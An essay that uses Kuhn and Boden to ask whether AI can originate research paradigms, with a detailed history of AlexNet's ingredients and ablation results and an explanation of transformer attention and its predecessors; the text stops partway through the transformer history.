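# Can AI originate new research paradigms, or only incremental advances?

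## What counts as a new paradigm

A research paradigm is the set of theories, methods, standards and model solutions that a scientific community shares, and from which its members learn which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, gave the word this meaning. He thought that most research happens within a paradigm and that a field occasionally abandons its paradigm for another. Whether AI can originate a paradigm, or only make advances within those people have built, became a live question when AI systems began to produce their own research results.

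*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes two of those results. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, in a few hours, a combinatorics problem he had worked on for several weeks. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

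People had posed both problems, and most recent assessments place AI's contribution at about that level. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), AI systems have produced nothing comparable to the most transformative discoveries in science, and they work best inside research programmes that human scientists design. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly concludes that "AI scientists", systems that carry out several steps of research on their own, are valuable for everyday science but have made few deep conceptual leaps. These judgements rest on a short record. Whether it reflects a lasting limit depends partly on what a paradigm is, which is less obvious than the word's popularity suggests.

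### Kuhn's cycle

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) describes mature sciences as alternating between long periods of normal science and short upheavals. In normal science, scientists take a past achievement as their foundation and work on the puzzles it leaves open, without trying to overturn it. When they meet an anomaly, a result that should not occur under the paradigm, they usually set it aside or adjust the theory to fit. If anomalies persist in important areas, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, rival versions of the theory multiply, and the field enters a crisis. A revolution occurs if the community replaces the paradigm, in whole or in part, with an incompatible one. Normal science then resumes on the new foundation.

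Copernican astronomy is the standard example of a new paradigm. Greek astronomers had developed a system, named after Ptolemy, in which the sun and planets move around the earth on combinations of circles. It predicted the planets' positions very well but never perfectly, and for centuries the field's normal science was closing the gaps. Astronomers could always close a particular gap by adjusting the circles, but according to Kuhn, the system grew complicated much faster than it grew accurate, and a correction in one place tended to create a discrepancy in another. By the early sixteenth century, many of Europe's best astronomers thought the system was failing to solve the problems it was meant to solve. Copernicus, who complained that the tradition had produced a monster, put the sun at the centre instead.

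Copernicus's system was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it won few converts for almost a century after his death. Most of the work that eventually persuaded people came later. Kepler's tables of planetary positions were far more precise than any based on Ptolemy's system, and the telescope showed that Venus has phases like the moon's, as the Copernican theory had suggested it should.

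The idea was also very old. Aristarchus had proposed a sun-centred system in the third century BC, and astronomers ignored him. Kuhn argues that this was because earth-centred astronomy had no problems at the time that a sun-centred system could have solved.

Kuhn later loosened the scheme. In a 1969 postscript he wrote that a crisis usually, but not always, precedes a revolution, and that a new instrument or law from one specialty can set off a crisis in another. He also wrote that a revolution can be small, perhaps affecting a community of fewer than twenty-five people, so a machine would not need to match Einstein to start one. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who introduced the anniversary edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (2012), thought the structure "all too neat" and noted that Kuhn took physics as his model for all the sciences. A contribution that reorganises a field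 without passing through every stage of Kuhn's cycle should therefore still count as a new paradigm.

### The shared framework and the model solution

Critics complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in more than twenty ways. He reduced them to two in the postscript. The broad sense, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix, covers everything the members of a community share, including theories, values, techniques and instruments. The narrow sense, which he called an exemplar, is a single solved problem that others imitate.

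The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* uses Newton's theory of gravity to illustrate how an exemplar changes the standards for a good explanation. Many in the seventeenth century thought the theory a poor explanation, because it had bodies attract each other across empty space with no mechanism to carry the force. Later physicists took Newton's solution as their model. When Coulomb proposed a law of electrical attraction that also lacked a mechanism, they did not object, and they counted its resemblance to Newton's equation in its favour.

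An AI could conceivably write an exemplar, which can be a single paper. But a disciplinary matrix belongs to a group of practitioners, so no individual, human or artificial, produces one alone.

Kuhn also held that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure. He took the word from geometry, where no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. One can still compare the two lengths, and Kuhn insisted that one can still compare paradigms. But comparing paradigms is difficult because scientists on either side disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, their training affects what they observe, and they use the same words with different meanings. For example, mass is conserved in Newton's physics but convertible with energy in Einstein's. Kuhn concluded that in choosing between paradigms there is "no standard higher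 than the assent of the relevant community".

This raises a difficulty for any automated researcher that has to grade its own ideas. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, points out that AI scientists judge a proposal by signs such as agreement with established results or a good score in simulated peer review, and that a really new framing would probably do badly on all of them. The worry is fair, but human reviewers have the same weakness. Even "incommensurable" paradigms can be compared to some extent. Kuhn listed criteria that scientists keep across revolutions (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness), though he thought people could reasonably weigh them differently. A new paradigm also tends to win support by solving the puzzles that had put the old one in trouble, and a machine could check some of that.

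### Hard results, new ideas and new paradigms

Arguments about AI and discovery often confuse hard results, new ideas and new paradigms. A hard result answers a question that a field already asks, by standards that it already has. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a hard result because mathematicians already knew exactly what would settle the question. A new idea is a concept, method or way of posing problems that the field lacked, and it need not be difficult or have any effect. Aristarchus had one, as did Rey, Hooke and Mayow, who suggested in the seventeenth century that burning bodies absorb something from the air, when this had no bearing on any problem that chemists considered pressing. A new paradigm exists only when a community organises its work around a new idea.

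An idea that could reorganise a field in this way is a paradigm-level contribution, and it becomes a paradigm when the field adopts it. Solving a hard problem is therefore poor evidence of originality, since a system could solve every open problem in a field without changing the assumptions behind them. But a hard result may also include a new idea. The OpenAI model used number theory to solve a geometry problem, and whether that leads to a new style of work depends on what geometers now do with it.

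The lack of an AI-made paradigm by late 2026 is weak evidence that AI can't produce one. Newton's physics took more than half a century to be generally accepted, particularly on the European continent, and AI systems have been doing research for only a few years. Even after a paradigm is adopted, credit can be hard to assign, as Kuhn showed with the discovery of oxygen.

### Three kinds of creativity

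Kuhn's account is mostly about communities. The usual vocabulary for the novelty of ideas comes from Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and sorts both by how they arise.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules allow but nobody has yet produced. A chemist who works out a new molecule within a known family is exploring. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden's example is Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring. Exploring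 could not have reached that answer as long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were basically open strings of carbon atoms. Boden does not belittle the other two kinds. She thinks most historically new work is exploratory, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring.

Kuhn's revolutions look like transformational creativity on the scale of a whole field. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) formalizes this connection. It represents a field as a network in which each rule points to the assumptions it needs, and the axioms are the assumptions that need nothing further. The "transformative potential" of an item v is the number of items that depend on it, T(v) = |depends(v)|. Any rule R that is not an axiom depends on some other item u. Everything that depends on R also depends on u, and so does R itself, so T(u) is at least T(R)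 + 1. The highest score therefore belongs to an axiom. Without Euclid's parallel postulate, for instance, the angles of a triangle need no longer add up to 180 degrees.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It measures only how much of a field a change would disturb, not whether the change is an improvement. Schapiro and colleagues do not try to reconstruct how Copernicus or Einstein arrived at their changes.

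Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial change of rule makes something new possible. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) sharpens the point by arguing that one can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only after specifying the starting space. For example, if Kekulé's starting space already included closed chains, he was exploring it rather than transforming it.

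Surprisingly, she also ranked combination in 2009 as the most difficult kind of creativity for a computer. Generating combinations is trivial, but picking out the valuable ones takes knowledge about the world that no program then had. Transformation seemed easier, because evolutionary programs already made random changes to their own rules. In an essay for the philosophy website IAI, she identified judging relevance and value as the key problem. Language models now have much of the missing knowledge, so her ranking is probably out of date. The problem of judging value remains, because altering a rule is easy but someone or something still has to recognise the rare alteration worth keeping.

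### The argument in dispute

Most of the systems now in question have a language model at their centre. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of a document, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors over trillions of words. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Finally, developers run the model as an agent, in a loop where it can search documents, execute code or call a proof checker, read the results and try again, often with many attempts in parallel. Some also connect it to a laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines an AI scientist as an agent that observes the real world through experiments and forms models to predict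 and explain what it observes.

The sceptical case mostly concerns the text-prediction stage. Jeannot's version is that language models, however sophisticated, recombine the material they learned from, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon the concepts available in 1905. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued along similar lines in an essay on "The Einstein AI Model", which a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly connects to Kuhn. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

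1. AI systems can only recombine what their training data contain.
2. A paradigm-level contribution requires more than recombination.
3. So AI systems cannot originate a paradigm-level contribution.

The conclusion follows only if "recombination" means the same thing in both premises, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people mean by it. If it means any new arrangement of existing words and symbols, then a text predictor does nothing else, but premise 2 is false because Einstein's 1905 paper was also such an arrangement. If it means joining existing ideas without changing the rules of the field, premise 2 is true almost by definition, and the argument depends on premise 1, which is now a strong claim about what machines cannot do.

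Testing premise 1 in that strong sense requires naming in advance an output that would count as more than recombination, and making sure that the training data do not already contain it. Jeannot suggests giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and asking for special relativity. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test. One clean success would refute the premise. A failure would be less conclusive, since the model might be too weak or the surviving texts too few.

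Premise 2 is a historical claim. To test it, one can take an accepted paradigm-level contribution, list the ideas and tools available to its originator, and ask whether the contribution is more than a combination of them. One clear case of mere combination would refute the premise. The answer will depend on how finely the list divides those ideas and tools, and Kuhn's description could support either side. He observed that new paradigms ordinarily keep much of the old vocabulary and apparatus but put them in new relations to one another. The two camps disagree largely over whether this counts as recombination.

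Djajadikerta gives the best concrete reason to think premise 1 is true of a system that only predicts from a fixed record. In the nineteenth century, William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell steadily with height above the Thames, and he blamed bad air collecting in low places. A model that learned from Farr's records could have forecast which districts would suffer next. Djajadikerta argues that it could not have arrived at a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded that variable. Pasteur and Koch discovered the role of microbes in disease by using microscopes and culture dishes.

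But the example also suggests a way out, because a system that can order a new measurement is not limited to the variables someone else chose to record. Search with feedback can have a similar effect without a laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only from the rules and its own games, so it had no human games to recombine, and it found moves that surprised grandmasters. Premise 1 may therefore hold for a pure text predictor but fail for the agents that laboratories now run. How much this helps depends on the quality of the feedback. The rules of chess determine who has won, but in 1905 the known experiments did not decide between Einstein and his older contemporary Hendrik Lorentz, whose theory explained the same results about equally well while keeping the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

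## The deep learning revival and Kuhn's pattern

The revival of neural networks is a good first case for checking premise 2, that a paradigm-level contribution requires more than recombination. It is recent and well documented, and many people regard it as a paradigm shift. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research, notes that Kuhn's model has already been used to describe how computer vision adopted deep learning.

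A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, and the network learns by changing the weights until its outputs are right. Deep learning means doing this with many layers. Until 2012, few researchers in computer vision used deep learning. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet in a contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. They won by a wide margin, and by 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network.

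### The ingredients and their dates

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates several of AlexNet's ingredients back decades. In the paper that describes the network, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, credit others for much of the rest. In rough order of age, the main ingredients of the revival were:

- Backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Hooker counts inventions in 1963 and 1976, before David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.
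- Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image and so need far fewer weights. Kunihiko Fukushima and Sei Miyake published one in 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989.
- Training on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that manufacturers designed for video games. Researchers had run neural networks on them since 2004.
- Layer-wise pretraining, which Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2006. It trains a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before the main training begins.
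- ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published in 2009. The annual contest began in 2010.
- Rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Vinod Nair and Hinton proposed them for this kind of network in 2010.
- Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer each time the network sees a training image, so that no unit can depend on a particular other one. Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues released it in July 2012.

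Dropout was the only new technique in AlexNet in 2012, and the network's builders presented it as a computationally efficient way to get the benefit of averaging many models, which was already standard practice. They left out pretraining, the most celebrated of the recent ideas, to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help.

### What each part was worth

AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights. The first five were convolutional, and in the last three every unit connected to every unit of the layer before. With 60 million weights and 650,000 units, the network was too big for the memory of one GPU, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues split it across two consumer GPUs that exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times.

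The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet won with an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%, and a single one gave 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is probably 16.4% against 26.2%.

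Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured how much some of the parts contributed. The figures below are in percentage points, and top-1 error counts only the model's first guess.

| Part | Gain in top-1 error | Gain in top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not reported |
| Network on two GPUs instead of a smaller one on a single GPU | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalisation, which damps a unit when its neighbours are very active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
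| Overlapping pooling, a change in how the network condenses its filters' outputs | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random shifts in the colours of training images | over 1 | not reported |
| Averaging guesses over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The network's special design features explain little of the result. The second GPU, the normalisation and the overlapping pooling together cut top-5 error by 2.7 points, assuming their effects add up. A single AlexNet beat the runner-up by 8 points, so it would probably have won comfortably without any of the three. Most of the lead seems to have come simply from training a big convolutional network on over a million labelled images.

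The paper gives no accuracy figures for the parts that made this possible. Rectified units sped up training. In a test on a small network, they reached the same training error six times faster than the older kind of unit, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without them. Dropout and the use of cropped and mirrored copies of the training images prevented overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning something general. The network overfitted substantially when either was removed, but the paper does not report how much this reduced accuracy. Dropout, the one new ingredient, may therefore have been important, but its contribution cannot be determined from the paper.

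### What the ingredients leave over

If almost every part was old, the Toronto group must have contributed something else, possibly engineering skill. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a sociological history of AI, includes an interview with a French computer vision researcher who remembered the two-GPU program as an astonishing feat of programming, without which the network would never have worked. The researcher also overstated the network's size, at 100 million weights, so the memory may be exaggerated, but the technical claim is plausible. In 2012, the same year as the Toronto network, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

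The second candidate, the conviction that scale would work, was a minority view in 2012 but hardly a new one. Krizhevsky and his colleagues held it, writing that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". The Google team presumably believed something similar, since it was willing to use 16,000 cores. Hinton and others had already argued in a series of essays in the early 1980s that neural networks would need massive parallel computation.

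The third candidate is the choice of problem, but much of the credit for that belongs to people other than those who solved it. The established image contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and just under 20,000 images in 2010. ImageNet's contest, which started as a "taster" event alongside PASCAL, had 1,000 categories and nearly 1.5 million images. According to Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), sceptics asked Deng why anyone would try thousands of objects before a program could recognise one well. His group went ahead anyway, and no neural network entered the contest in its first two years. The contest later made deep learning famous, but his group had not set it up with deep learning in mind.

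The rest was mostly judgement. Someone had to decide that a neglected method deserved a serious attempt on an unusually large problem, drop a fashionable component, and get the software to work. This was difficult and valuable, but it introduced no new concepts.

### The controversy of the 1960s

Kuhn's scheme is one way to explain the neglect. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, traces the neglect to a dispute over the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Proponents of the rival approach, symbolic AI, wanted to build intelligence out of explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and the two camps opposed each other from the beginning. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both in the symbolic camp, set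 out to show decisively what perceptrons could not do, and published the results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

The best-known limitation, that a single threshold unit cannot compute "exclusive or", has a short proof. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights a and b, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. Exclusive or is 1 when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so a and b must each exceed t. Then a + b exceeds 2t, and therefore also exceeds t, since t is not negative. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so a + b must not exceed t. No choice of weights and threshold meets all these conditions.

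A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can compute the function easily. Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers would overcome some of the worst limitations, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about such networks, and many readers thought the book had discredited neural networks altogether.

According to Olazaran, Minsky and Papert's book appeared after neural network research had begun to decline. Their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, when neural network researchers were stuck on the training problem and some had begun to leave. By 1969 one of the three main groups had moved to robotics within the symbolic approach and another to engineering applications outside neural networks. Rosenblatt was isolated and had lost the support of the funding agencies. He died in a boating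 accident in 1971. In 1996 Olazaran added that the "official" reading of the dispute, that neural networks had to be abandoned, gained its authority from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution.

Olazaran's sociological account claims more than his evidence requires. He holds that one side's technical superiority in a controversy results from its victory and so can't explain it. But the proof above would be valid whoever had won, and it would still be true that nobody could then train a network with several adjustable layers. He argues convincingly for a narrower claim, that the leap from single-layer networks to all neural networks was a judgement people could reasonably have contested. Rosenblatt's group did contest it, without success.

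### Anomalies and crises

This first turn, away from neural networks, fits part of Kuhn's pattern. A research community met a persistent failure in an important area, lost confidence and switched to a rival approach. The turn back in the 1980s also fits to some degree. Some researchers in symbolic AI were having trouble modelling certain kinds of intelligent behaviour, and several joined the Parallel Distributed Processing group, which brought neural networks back into the mainstream of AI. Paul Werbos had worked out a method similar to backpropagation in the 1970s, but met resistance to the idea of using it for neural networks. When Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams produced their version in 1986, they had allies, funding and computers that Werbos had lacked. Minsky and Papert renewed their criticism in 1988, and this time few people accepted it.

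The return was far from complete. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to some 106,000 publications on neural networks with citations to some 66,000 on symbolic methods. Symbolic work led from the early 1960s, and neural networks became clearly dominant again in the mid-1990s. Yet LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have written that mainstream computer vision and machine learning largely abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. Both claims can be true, because the citation count covers every field that used neural networks, and the methods AlexNet beat in 2012 were not symbolic AI.

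The runner-up's program also learned, using a statistical method to classify images from features that people had designed, such as patterns of edges. AlexNet learned its features from the pixels. In the interview that Cardon and colleagues quote, the French researcher said that the people who lost did not necessarily believe in formal logic, but did believe that one should understand and be able to explain each step of a program. In the researcher's view, AlexNet wiped out ten years of that kind of refinement.

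It is hard to find a crisis in computer vision before the 2012 ImageNet result. Progress had slowed. The best error rate in the contest's first two years was 25.8%, and the runner-up in 2012 did no better. But people in the field do not seem to have thought their approach was failing. The most likely anomalies are the four computer vision contests that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, the last of them ten days before the ImageNet result. Few people treated those wins as a reason to change course. In Kuhn's sequence, anomalies weaken the old paradigm and rivals then multiply. In 2012 the rival produced the result that the old approach could not explain, and the field switched soon afterward.

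AlexNet strained the expectation, which its builders shared, that a network with far more weights than its training data could determine would overfit badly. They calculated that each training label supplied only about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels gave roughly 12 million bits with which to fix 60 million weights, and they therefore took great care to prevent overfitting. Networks with far more weights than examples kept working, and explaining why became a research problem in its own right. This puzzle probably did not cause the revival of deep learning, since hardly anyone was discussing it in those terms beforehand.

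### Whether a benchmark settled it

A simpler explanation of the shift to deep learning does not require a crisis. Everyone had accepted the contest's fixed set of test images and its measure of error before AlexNet appeared, and AlexNet did much better than the other entries. The computer vision community changed its methods in about two years, whereas Copernicus had won few converts almost a century after his death. The difference is easy to understand if both sides in computer vision already agreed on what counted as success, since on Kuhn's view the two sides of a revolution lack that agreement.

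Dotan and Milli think this account is too simple. They compare a type of model, such as deep networks, to a Kuhnian paradigm, because researchers who commit to one choose problems that suit it, look for solutions within it, and build the tools it needs. They argue that people committed to different types of model would also disagree about how to compare them. ImageNet rewarded accuracy when data and computing power were plentiful, which is where deep networks do best. A test with little data, or one of causal or logical reasoning, might have favoured other methods. They suggest that the ImageNet win converted the field, as earlier wins had not, because the dataset's size made people hope that success there would carry over to other tasks. As late as 2019, a group of computer vision researchers pointed out that nobody had systematically tested that hope.

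This explains well why ImageNet mattered more than the Swiss team's victories. It is weaker evidence that the two sides could not be compared, because Deng's group built the contest before deep networks were a serious contender, and the losers had chosen to compete in it. The argument applies better to what happened afterwards. The computing power used for notable AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months after. Researchers increasingly expected progress to come from larger datasets and more computation, and companies built software and chips to support this. The same expectation later led to enthusiasm for scaling up language models, which use a different design called the transformer.

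### Hardware as the explanation

Hooker, a researcher at Google when she wrote her essay, would attribute much of the story to luck. She uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which involves many simple operations that a computer can do at the same time. An ordinary processor works through instructions more or less one after another and fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. GPUs were designed for games and films, but they happened to suit the task because they can do thousands of small calculations at once. Special machines for neural networks existed in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they were too expensive to keep improving.

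Software also favored symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages that handled logical expressions well but made neural networks cumbersome to program. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the tools so well.

Hooker's argument explains why LeCun's networks of 1989 did not take over in 1990, but it explains the exact timing of the revival less well. Researchers had been training networks on GPUs for eight years by 2012, so cheap parallel hardware was not enough. The large labelled dataset appeared only in 2009, and someone still had to combine it with GPU training. Hooker herself says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

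*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper about research in the era of large language models, adds Kuhn's point that normal science shapes the development of new tools. Chip makers spent decades on the incremental work of making transistors smaller and adding parallelism. If that is what unlocked deep learning, then steady progress in one field made an upheaval in another possible.

The same mechanism can keep good ideas from catching on. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017 to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their difficulty with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that companies built in response to deep learning's success. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, whose dominance may hold back alternatives that lack suitable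 chips. So when an idea fails to catch on, that is poor evidence that it could not have reorganised a field, whether it came from a person or a machine.

### A revolution or a long rivalry

The deep learning revival was arguably not a Kuhnian revolution. The winning idea was decades old, the field that changed was not in crisis, and the competing approaches were judged on the same benchmarks. Dotan and Milli point out that a type of model is not a theory of anything, and that supporters of different types do not disagree about what the world is like or use the same words with different meanings. They think the only part of Kuhn's account that applies is the disagreement over standards.

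They also draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos for the longer history. He described science as a competition between research programmes. Scientists in each programme protect a core of assumptions by adjusting less important ones when something goes wrong. This seems to fit neural networks better. Their supporters kept the core idea for half a century, blamed failures on too little data or computing power, and turned out to be largely right. Kuhn also described an early stage of a science in which schools compete before any paradigm takes hold, and AI before 2012 looks a lot like that.

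The case for calling AlexNet a paradigm-level contribution rests on what changed afterwards. Cardon and colleagues describe a reversal in what a program is. In the older approach, people supply the rules or the model and the machine calculates results from them. In deep learning, people supply examples of the desired results and training produces the rules. Researchers who had spent their careers designing features had to do different work, and a system that nobody could explain became an acceptable solution. The field had changed both which problems it worked on and how it judged solutions. AlexNet also served as an exemplar in Kuhn's narrow sense, a solved problem that thousands of people imitated. It seems reasonable to count it as a paradigm-level contribution even though it did not come about in the way Kuhn described.

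### The consequences for premise 2

If AlexNet counts as a new paradigm, premise 2 is doubtful, because AlexNet changed the rules of its field by combining mostly familiar parts at a larger scale. Only one of its ingredients was new, and that was a way of doing something familiar with less computation. LeCun recalls that Fei-Fei Li asked him after the presentation whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and that he replied they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, and he had an interest in the answer, but the dates of the ingredients largely support him.

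A defender of the premise could reply that AlexNet only vindicated a paradigm and that the originality lay in earlier work by Rosenblatt or by Rumelhart's group in 1986. But that work also built on existing ideas, so looking further back doesn't obviously change the result. According to Olazaran, Rumelhart's group arrived at backpropagation by generalising a learning rule that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had devised for single-layer networks. Two other influential networks of the 1980s, Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine, borrowed the ideas of energy and temperature from statistical physics. Earlier sources can be traced like this as far back as records go. Rosenblatt's decision to build a learning machine out of simplified neurons looks like the best candidate for something more than recombination, although it drew on earlier models of the brain.

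The other reply is that selecting the right combination is more than recombination. This has some merit, because Schmidhuber's team had combined many of the same parts and won contests without persuading the field, and the Google team had the conviction but not the efficient hardware. But it changes the sceptic's argument. If good judgement about which old ideas to pursue separates a paradigm-level contribution from an ordinary one, then the question for AI is whether machines can acquire that judgement. Pointing out that they recombine their training data does not answer it.

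AlexNet can't show that AI systems will originate new paradigms. A contest with a fixed test set made the group's judgement easy to check, and most candidates for a new paradigm have no such test. The case also comes from engineering, where an idea can be accepted because it works better, before anyone understands why. Special relativity required physicists to change what they meant by time, and faster computers alone could not have led them to it.

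## Where the transformer came from

In 2017, eight researchers working at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a program for translation. It is a better candidate than AlexNet for an advance that went beyond recombining existing ideas, because it looked like a new kind of network rather than an enlarged old one. But one researcher has long argued that he published a version of it in 1991.

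### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention is an operation that updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. The network first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices that it learned in training, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results). A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weighted sum of the values becomes the output. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as

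Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key.

In this example with made-up numbers, the three tokens are "the dog barked" and d = 4. The query for "barked" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "barked". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. Softmax raises e to each of these, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "barked" is (0.33, 0.91), and most of it comes from "dog".

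Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size is √d. Large scores make softmax put almost all the weight on one token. Small changes in the scores then hardly affect the weights, so the gradients used in training are close to zero. Without the division, "dog" would have received a weight of 0.87.

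The network can do all of this for every token at once. But it has to compare every token with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

### The predecessors

Before 2017 the best translation programs were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and update a running summary called the state. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a computer can't process the tokens of a sentence in parallel, and the state tends to lose information from far back. The usual remedy for this memory loss was the LSTM, a recurrent unit with a protected memory that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Most of the transformer's predecessors were attempts to get around either the memory loss or the lack of parallelism.

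The earliest is Schmidhuber's own *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), which used two networks without feedback loops. A slow network learned in the ordinary way, and its outputs changed the weights of a fast network at every time step, so that the fast weights served as short-term memory. In one version, the slow network produced a number for each input unit and each output unit of the fast network, and each connection's weight changed by the product of the numbers at its two ends. In tiny tests, the system learned to switch on a single output when event B occurred for the first time since event A, and to remember in which of three slots a driver had parked a car. It had no softmax or separate query, and it was not tested on language.

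Alex Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes a neural network that writes out a given text in handwriting, so it has to keep track of which letter it is on. At each step, the network places a soft window over the text, made of several bell curves whose location, width and weight it controls. The window can only move forward, which suits handwriting but not translation, where word order changes.

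Translation programs at the time had an encoder, which squeezed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, so they kept one vector for each source word. Before writing each new word, the decoder scored all of these vectors with a small network, applied softmax to the scores and took the weighted sum of the vectors. This raised the BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 17.82 to 26.75, with the largest gain on long sentences. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. This was attention in nearly its modern form, but the model still relied on two recurrent networks, which had to process words one at a time.

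Two related designs applied attention to a separate memory. The neural Turing machine, which Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind published in 2014, compared a key with the rows of a memory and learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting. End-to-end memory networks (2015) read stored sentences several times and did well at answering questions in simple language. Both still worked through steps that each depended on the one before, and neither group tried translation.

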